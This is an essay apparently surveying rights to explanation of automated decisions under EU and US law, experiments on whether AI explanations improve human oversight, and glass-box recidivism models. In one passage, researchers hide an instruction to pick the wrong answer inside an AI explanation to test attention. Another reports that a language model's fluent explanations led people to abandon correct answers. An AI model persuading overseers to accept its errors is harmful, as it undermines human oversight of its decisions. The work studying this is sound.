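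Dun & Bradstreet supplied CK's score, but the phone operator refused her. In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21, December 2023), an earlier case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. According to Górski, it is enough that the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise the agency could avoid responsibility by saying that it made no decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

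The phrase "draws strongly" limits when Article 22 applies. A loan officer who reads the score, looks at the rest of the file and sometimes goes against the score has arguably made a human decision, which Article 22 may not cover. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold. Górski points out that it applies whenever automated processing is "involved" in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

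National courts had been cautious before the 2025 judgment. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the factors' general weights, which apply across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar approach. In the toy case, those weights would be 2, −40 and 10, which is enough. With a complex model, such averages could leave out the factor that decided the applicant's own case. The courts' approach is hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result that the company reached about one person.

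### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The right does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

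Article 86 is wider than the GDPR right in one respect: it also covers decisions made by a person, as long as they are based on the system's output. For example, a sentence would not be excluded just because a judge decided it after reading a risk score. The article is narrower in other respects, since it does not mention the system's logic and puts the duty on the deployer, which may have bought the software and know little about how it works. It is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the article will have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

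Judging by the published texts, the right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, though a recent amending law makes that date less certain. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date, which is when most of the Act began to apply. In July 2026 the EU passed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union (2026) limit the delay to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies (European Commission, *Article 86*), and the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) go from Article 77 to Article 95 without changing it.

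However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date these rules start to apply to Annex III uses. An employer who used software to help reject a candidate could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so there is nothing to explain. The candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Both readings are reasonable, so anyone who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be wise to rely on the GDPR too, where it applies.

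### Refusal notices in the United States

US law requires less explanation, but requires it more often. Under Regulation B, a lender must either give its principal reasons in a letter, called an adverse-action notice, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, which would be true in the toy case but of no use to the applicant.

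The consumer bureau that administers the regulation told lenders in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that they must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. The guidance interprets that duty but does not create it, so the duty would remain if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

A reason can be specific and still very short. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The toy applicant could get a lawful letter with two lines, "missed payments" and "length of residence". The applicant would learn which entries in the file to check, but not that ten years at the address would have been enough. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would give such a figure, but if it gave only one variation, it might not mention the address.

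The American letters are also useful to regulators, because an examiner can go through thousands of them and count how often "length of residence" appears, and for whom. Counterfactuals would be harder to tally, since each gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision for one person.

### What legal experts found missing

Whether any of these methods would satisfy the GDPR depends partly on how lawyers judge them. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions to ask them this question. They received nine complete questionnaires and conducted six interviews of about half an hour each.

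The experts had to imagine being a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank used a random forest to refuse anyone whose risk score was too high. The model was trained on German credit data and was right about 81.5 per cent of the time. Each expert considered two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly marked as high-risk and one whom it had marked wrongly. For each customer, the expert saw three explanations, each with a short text. One was always a SHAP chart of the model as a whole. The other two came from a set of three: a SHAP chart for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE, one giving the grounds for the refusal and the other what would have reversed it.

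Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand, lacking information the law requires, and unsuitable for contesting the decision or checking whether it was lawful. The chart of the whole model did worst. Experts complained that it contained nothing about the customer, and they also wanted to see the training data and the final percentage that made someone high-risk. Several wanted plain written text instead of charts, and one called the individual SHAP chart "too difficult for me".

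DiCE did somewhat better. In a small majority of answers, the experts rated its counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision, and one noted that customers could use them to verify that the bank had entered their data correctly. But the experts wanted to know how the method had selected these changes from all the possible ones, which is the question of distance again. They also rated DiCE inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought it would be great for making customers happy, since it showed them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. With LORE, the experts could not tell what would happen if something other than the item in the rule changed.

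The experts' answers did not differ noticeably between cases where the model had been right about the customer and cases where it had been wrong. One expert said that the need for information was the same either way, because what mattered was how the model worked. That is a reasonable position for a lawyer, but the experts also gave no sign of finding the explanation of a mistaken refusal more suspicious than that of a correct one.

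These are the opinions of nine people about a made-up bank, and only four of them saw LORE. State and colleagues chose the participants for their expertise and do not claim that the results hold generally. They asked the experts to judge the explanations, but did not test whether anyone could use one to spot an unlawful decision. They also told the experts to take the bank's point of view and gave them only honest explanations, which may be why the questionnaires showed no concern about a conflict of interest between bank and customer. In the interviews, where the experts could give their own views, one saw "conflicts in many dimensions", but most still leaned the other way. The complaint about lawfulness deserves the most weight, because it came from people who advise on lawfulness and it fits what the methods are built to report.

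### The case for justification

Górski concludes from complaints like these that the law should require a justification of the decision instead of a technical explanation. He argues that technical explanations grew out of developers' needs, and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. Under his proposal, which he calls "justifiable AI", the justification would set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply to it, and a chain of argument from these to the decision.

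Górski's main argument is a comparison with judges. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from how they later defend it. A judge may reach a decision through intuition, mood or bias, and nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. The parties get a written judgment with legal reasons, and a higher court examines those reasons. Górski adds that a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided the matter, and that a bank likewise should not be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit agency's score.

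Much of this is persuasive. Selbst and Barocas similarly observed that people can know a model's rules without knowing whether those rules are acceptable, and the experts in the State study were asking for something that a SHAP chart could not contain. Górski would read the right to an explanation broadly, so that it covers both technical explanation and justification. But he also describes with approval an approach in which the model's inner workings stay closed and the company explains how the model fits into its procedure. The problem with this approach is that a justification can be sound in every part and still have nothing to do with the decision.

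Suppose the toy lender writes to the refused applicant, "You have missed two payments. Our terms allow us to refuse applicants with a poor payment record, and the law obliges us to lend responsibly." A court could check the payments, the terms and the law, and find every sentence accurate, without knowing anything about the model. Yet the lender would have approved someone with the same income and the same two missed payments who had lived at their address for ten years, since that person scores 600. Length of residence made the difference, and the letter does not mention it. If long residence is a stand-in for race in that area, the justification has hidden the fact the court most needed.

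The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks, because a judge who writes the reasons also took the decision and can at least try to make the decision follow from the reasons. The person who drafts the bank's letter did not calculate the score. The law also does not always accept a human being's justification at face value. When an employer says it dismissed an employee for poor performance and the employee alleges discrimination, the tribunal asks whether poor performance actually caused the dismissal.

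Sometimes the cause of a decision hardly matters. If a loan officer ignores the score and refuses the loan for reasons the officer is prepared to defend, those reasons justify a new decision, which a court can review like any other. The cause also hardly matters when the only question is whether the result meets a fixed legal standard, such as whether a borrower could afford the repayments. But a justification alone cannot answer a complaint that the company used forbidden or false information. CK's case was of this kind. She had already received a coherent account of her good credit, but it did not describe the profile that led to her refusal.

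Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the details of the case and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. The rules might well keep the argument consistent. But if the underlying attribution misrepresents how the credit model reached its decision, the written justification will repeat that error, and a judge would find it more convincing than the chart.

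A court or regulator can still use a justification if it treats the stated reason as a claim about how the model behaves and tests it. The lender in the example says it refused the loan because of two missed payments. An examiner can keep the missed payments, change the years at the address from one to ten, and run the model again. The refusal becomes an approval, so the missed payments cannot be the whole reason. The examiner does not have to understand the model to do this, and can choose the counterfactual instead of accepting the one the lender preferred.

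## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

The nine data-protection experts only gave their opinions. Researchers who study how people work with computers run experiments on how explanations affect people's decisions. The participants are mostly members of the public, paid a few dollars online to judge loans, flats or meals with an AI's help. In several of the best-known experiments, explanations made people more likely to go along with the AI even when it was wrong. In a few, explanations helped people catch errors, and the conditions that made this possible matter a good deal to an overseer.

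### Decide, see the advice, decide again

Researchers start with cases whose answers they know, including some that the AI gets wrong. Each participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's answer and then decides again. The researchers randomly assign participants to see either only the answer or the answer with an explanation, so they can attribute any difference in decisions between the groups to the explanation. They record the first decision so they can tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with a wrong answer changed their mind after seeing it or had already made the same mistake.

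*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them collected decisions in steps like these. Other experiments show the advice straight away, which is closer to a judge opening a file that already contains a risk score. In either design, people can accept a wrong answer (*overreliance*) or reject a right one (*underreliance*).

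An explanation can make people like a system more, trust it more, understand it better or decide more accurately, and any one of these can happen without the others. Trust is a belief, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance means acting on the system's output. A clerk with 200 files to clear may distrust a system and follow it anyway. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, which is more informative than asking them whether they understood.

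In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan requests with no AI, with an AI's answer alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but these improved their accuracy, while feature attributions did not. Judging the explanations only by how clear participants found them would therefore have undervalued the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was right, because people then relied on it more. This is useful to a lender, but it does not show that participants caught more of the AI's mistakes.

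### A hundred cases

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of people sees only its answers, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 78 |
| Share of the AI's errors caught | 30% | 10% |

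There are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one, and the number of correct decisions is the sum of the first two rows. Accuracy rose from 74 to 78 per cent with explanations, but only because people accepted 94 of the AI's answers instead of 82, and most of the answers were right. A developer could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy, even though someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading anything would have scored 80 per cent, higher than either group.

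For someone whose job is to oversee the AI, the explanations made things worse, because four more errors got through (18 instead of 14). But people also rejected eight fewer right answers, so the explanations do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is less than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for film recommendations, but it is much harder to assume when the AI is advising on whether to keep someone in custody.

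*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications with help from an AI that gave the right answer for 70 per cent of them. Participants decided, saw the AI's answer and decided again. One group got no explanations, and another could open a dashboard with five kinds, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. When people had the right answer and the AI contradicted them, those without explanations kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time on average, and those with the dashboard only 29 per cent. The dashboard thus roughly halved people's resistance to the AI's mistakes, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Overall accuracy was 62 per cent without explanations and 65 per cent with the dashboard, a difference that could easily be chance.

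### Explanations that raise acceptance

Earlier studies had often reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In one, participants had to spot deceptive reviews. People alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. When the AI is this much better, anything that makes people defer to it will improve their score, but the AI would still score higher alone.

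Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most, as chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a written argument of one or two sentences. The researchers wrote arguments for right and wrong options in the same style.

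On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI did alone. Adding an explanation left them at 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

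The book reviews were a partial exception, because the same kind of explanation helped people somewhat when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were so obvious that participants learned to be wary of the AI. The researchers told participants after each review whether their answer was right, and officials seldom get such feedback so quickly.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. In one version, a researcher chose the highlights, and when the AI's confidence was low, the explanation also supported the other answer. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw this version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group's decisions were not significantly better.

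Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the idea that a glass-box model should be safer because people can see exactly what it does. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. The shorter version of the formula used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

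People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's price estimates. They were no more inclined to follow the model on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see a formula corrected it less than people who could not. The result held when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to rule out confusion over New York prices.

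Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the figures on the screen took up attention that should have gone to the flat. Their last two experiments support this. In one, people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse than the others. In the other, some people saw a message in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and again the disadvantage essentially disappeared. The same thing could easily happen at the toy lender. A loan officer could check the sum, confirm that 40 years at an address earns 400 points, and never notice that the applicant is 25.

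### Thinking first and checking cheaply

One remedy is to make people think before they rely on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed this idea, known as *cognitive forcing*, from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's first hunch. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

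| How people worked | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little less than half of the performance people lost when shown a wrong suggestion, without lowering their overall score. The experiment cannot show how much of the fall from 49 to 8 per cent was due to the explanations, because no group saw suggestions without them. It does show that user satisfaction would be a bad way to choose between designs, because people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong.

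Having people decide before they see the AI's advice does not fully prevent overreliance. In a study by He and colleagues, everyone decided first, yet people who were given explanations still abandoned many correct answers. Cognitive forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, their success rate when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

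In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) objected that the explanations in earlier experiments were hardly worth reading. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, a sensible person will often skip it. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check, and tested this in five experiments with 731 people.

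Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and seems to have improved accuracy. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right, up") was no better than giving no explanation, because following the words took so much effort.

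In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and they accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

This is the best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. A highlighted route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A SHAP score such as "missed payments: −60" does not prove that an answer is right, but it can prompt an official to check the two payments against the bank statements. An explanation works somewhat like the highlighted route only if it leads to a record that can be checked, rather than offering weights alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route, whereas a real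 system may explain a wrong answer without any visible flaw, especially if the explanation is not faithful.

### Conversation and fluent text

Chatbots could make explanations easier to use, because people can ask about whatever puzzles them. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, in which interactive explanation that adapts to the user contributed most to people's understanding. The loan experiment by He and colleagues tested the idea by adding three chat versions to the dashboard. The first offered a menu of questions. The second also kept returning to the reasons people had given for their own first decision. The third let people type anything, and GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, wrote the replies from the output of the same explanation methods.

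| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Chat about the user's reasons | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's right answer when wrong themselves | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in the study, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

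People who talked to the language model spent the longest on the task but gave up their right answers most readily, significantly more so than people with the dashboard. The inputs they thought important also matched those that SHAP ranked highest least well. He et al. suggest that a fluent conversation makes people feel they understand a system better than they do.

The figures are imprecise because each group had only about 60 people, and each person saw only about three AI errors. He and colleagues added the language model, GPT-4, after they had registered their plan for the experiment, and that model is now old. A newer model might give better explanations, or it might just be more persuasive. Either way, an overseer should not assume that an explanation is safer because users can ask questions.

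People may not read written explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict which university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The explanations took the form of highlighting, a bar chart or a full text, and one group saw none. In one explanation the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, as a test of attention. Of the participants who took this test, 87 per cent missed the instruction, although all had passed an ordinary attention check. In 45 per cent of cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

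Spillner and colleagues admit that the hidden instruction was a harsh test. It was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI's advice matched the correct decision every participant had already made, so nobody had much reason to read on. People took nearly twice as long when the AI's advice differed from their decision. That is a sensible way to save effort, and their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the advice, to about the AI's own level. But when an official and an AI make the same mistake, the official has little reason to study the explanation, even though careful reading would be most valuable then.

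### How few methods anyone has tested on people

Most explanation methods have never been tested in experiments like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database of academic papers and found 18,254 on explainable or interpretable AI (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Only 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested explanations on people.

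That figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "user study", the usual name for such an experiment. The abstracts of the papers by Bansal and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues mention explainable AI and report experiments on people, but neither contains any of the phrases in the second search. Suh and colleagues say that even if they had missed nine papers out of ten, the share would be only 7 per cent. They also mention an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested a method on users. On any of these figures, an official offered an explanation tool has good reason to ask whether anyone has tested it on people, and to expect that the answer may be no.

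Some tests are also too weak to show much. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, or compared the new explanation with one that was obviously bad.

The better studies also disagree. Raees and Papangelis reviewed attempts to improve people's reliance on AI through explanations and other aids. Seven studies found an improvement, five found harm and six found no clear effect. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, but it does not support a general rule that explanations improve oversight.

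### From crowdworkers to officials

In 20 of those 22 studies the participants were novices. A judge or regulator may have weeks instead of seconds, staff who can look things up, and an opposing party eager to point out mistakes. Experiments with jurors, judges and lawyers are more directly relevant, but the general studies give some idea of which of these advantages are likely to matter.

Professional knowledge does not always prevent people from relying on an AI too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI, and to report after each case how much they trusted it. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses,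 compared with 40 per cent when it was higher. The study had only about 20 doctors in each group and no real patients, but the doctors were working in their own field, whereas a judge assessing a risk score usually is not.

Extra time alone doesn't protect people from an AI's errors. The people who talked to the language model took almost three times as long as those with no explanations, and resisted its errors least. But they spent that time on the system's own account of itself. An official can use a week to obtain the bank statements, which no participant in these experiments could do. Higher stakes should also help, as 50 cents did for people solving mazes, although an official who wrongly follows an AI doesn't always suffer the consequences.

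The official's greatest advantage over the participants in these experiments is probably the opposing party, who can challenge the AI's advice. Srinivasan and Thomason came closest to imitating one. When participants' trust was high, the AI gave reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong, and overreliance fell. Bansal and colleagues also tested presenting the case for two answers at once, and found no significant gain in accuracy. In both experiments the objections came from the same source as the advice. A defendant's lawyer has a motive to look for errors, and may have documents that the system never received. But many defendants and loan applicants have no expert, and some have no lawyer. An official who hears only from the AI's provider does not have this advantage.

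Officials also get less practice in noticing AI errors than participants in these experiments did. In most of the studies, the AI's advice was wrong in at least 16 per cent of cases, so participants had regular chances to become suspicious. An official whose system errs once in 200 cases has far fewer chances and, without quick feedback, may never learn that an error occurred.

Most of these participants were deciding single cases with advice, much as a judge does with a risk score, whereas a regulator decides whether a system should be on the market. The most relevant result for a regulator may be one that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention only briefly. They needed a flat that their model would badly misprice, and found one by reading the model's formula and seeing that extra bathrooms would add far too much to the price. The formula distracted participants who had a dozen flats to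 price, but it helped researchers who had time and were looking for a failure. A regulator's technical staff can work as those researchers did, but a judge who first sees the score on the morning of a hearing is much closer to the people pricing flats.

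## Models simple enough to read in full

A regulator's staff can look for failures in a model's formula only if the formula is short enough to read. Researchers have built models this simple, called glass-box models, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which is one of the most disputed uses of AI in court. The models are usually short lists of if-then rules or tables of points, and some of their developers argue that criminal courts should insist on them.

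### Three rules for predicting reoffending

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to produce this list:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
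- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In ten rounds of testing on records held back from training, lists like this one were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average. COMPAS, the commercial risk score, was right 66.0 per cent of the time on the same records, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS relies on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail. Neither result is impressive, because only 46 per cent of the defendants faced a new charge, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

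Anyone can apply the list by hand and object to its rules. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with a clean record will reoffend, and that a woman of the same age with three earlier offences will not. A court might well refuse to treat the sexes so differently. Angelino and colleagues also produced a list that used only age and earlier offences. It too was about as accurate as COMPAS, so leaving out sex would lose little accuracy.

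### How the computer finds the list

The method, called CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty added to a list's score for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005, so an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point. A list of three rules that gets 33.5 per cent of cases wrong scores 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. A fourth rule would improve the score only if it brought the error rate below 33 per cent.

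The rules came from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form about 1.8 million different lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. The program avoids checking them all by building each list from the top. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules did not apply to, so they can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. If the first two rules already score worse than the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with them. When no lists are left to check, the program has proved that no other list built from those conditions scores better on the training records. This took less than a minute for the Broward data.

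The proof covers only those records and conditions. In about three of the ten rounds, the best list had a fourth rule, which predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two earlier offences therefore depended on which records the researchers happened to hold back.

A points table gives a probability instead of a yes or no. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) presents two such tables, one for Broward County and one for Kentucky, both made with a related search. Each line that applies to a defendant adds one point.

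| Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under | At least 2 earlier arrests |
| At least 4 earlier charges for minor offences | At least 3 earlier arrests |
| Charged with something in the last three years | At least 5 earlier arrests |

In both places, totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points mean risks of about 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent respectively. A 25-year-old with one earlier arrest, charged two years ago, would be scored at about 50 per cent in Broward County and about 12 per cent in Kentucky. Lawmakers can also restrict what earns points. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) describes a search that accepts constraints reflecting the decision-maker's ethical values.

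### The argument for requiring them

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) begins by arguing that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. If an explanation matches a model's output 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which. Even an explanation that matched every output could be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A separate explanation could reproduce many of its predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", although the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it inferred from its own statistical model that COMPAS depended on race.

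The second premise is that courts would lose no accuracy by doing without black boxes. Rudin argues that when data consist of meaningful items such as age and number of arrests, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones. She suggests this is because limited data often allow many different models to come close to the best possible accuracy, and a large enough collection of such models probably includes a simple one. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, add that this is especially likely when chance has a large influence on the outcome, as it does on whether someone commits a crime in the next two years.

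Rudin also argues that black boxes cause practical errors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence. A judge may not know this, but would see such an omission at once in a points table. Clerical mistakes happen with readable tools too. Angelino and colleagues report that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, an openly published US points system with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases.

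Rudin derives a possible rule from these premises. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let companies sell black boxes but make them report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Criminal courts have mostly tolerated secret or unreadable systems, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did with COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. Garrett and Rudin apply the idea to these courts, proposing a presumption in favour of glass-box models in all criminal cases. The government would have to justify any exception with strong evidence. They base this on the right to a fair trial, equal protection and the rules on expert evidence.

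### Do simple models really match complex ones?

Matching COMPAS is not the same as matching the best that machine learning can do. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself says its published documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company disclosed it. Angelino and colleagues also compared their lists with eight other methods, including random forests, and found no significant difference.

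Wang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 12 prediction tasks each for Broward County and Kentucky, and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The best readable model and the best black box differed in AUC by at most 0.026 in Broward County and 0.015 in Kentucky.

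But the readable models that came closest were too long to fit on an index card. One was a set of charts, with up to one chart per input, and another was a 28-line table that a clerk could still work through with a calculator. In predicting any reoffending within two years in Kentucky, the three-line table had an AUC of about 0.71 among both black and white defendants, while the charts reached 0.74 and 0.75. The second premise therefore holds well for models that a patient expert can read, but less well for models that a judge can take in at a glance.

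Rudin co-wrote both studies, so independent work is valuable here. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment by Dressel and Farid on Broward County data. COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a simple statistical formula with five inputs and 64 per cent for members of the public who got feedback after each guess. This supports the claim that COMPAS gains no accuracy from its complexity.

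The same study also shows that comparing models by accuracy alone can mislead. In another set of Broward cases, only 11 per cent of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, so a rule predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 89 per cent of the time. COMPAS and the simple formula were no more accurate than that. The rule is easy to read, but a judge could not use it to tell one defendant from another. On data from a different risk tool, adding ten facts about matters such as work and drug use made the formula better at ranking people by risk but hardly changed the share of correct predictions. A court that wants to know whether a shorter model is as good should therefore ask for ranking figures as well as accuracy.

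The source of the training data affected predictive performance more than the model's readability did. When Wang and colleagues trained readable models on data from Broward County and used them in Kentucky to predict any reoffending within two years, AUC fell by between 0.046 and 0.120, several times the usual gap between readable and black-box models. A judge could not detect this drop by reading the model's rules.

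### Faults that reading does not reveal

The three-rule list is wrong about a third of the time, but a reader can't tell that from its wording. An overseer therefore needs a validation study (a test on cases with known answers) for a glass-box model just as much as for a black box. Reading a model can even distract people. In the experiment on the prices of flats, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its mistake.

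The list also does not use race, yet its error rates differ by race. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts. Angelino and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own lists. On average, black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). The rules count both youth and past crimes against a defendant. Discovering the gap required tabulating the errors by race, but the short list then made it much easier to explain.

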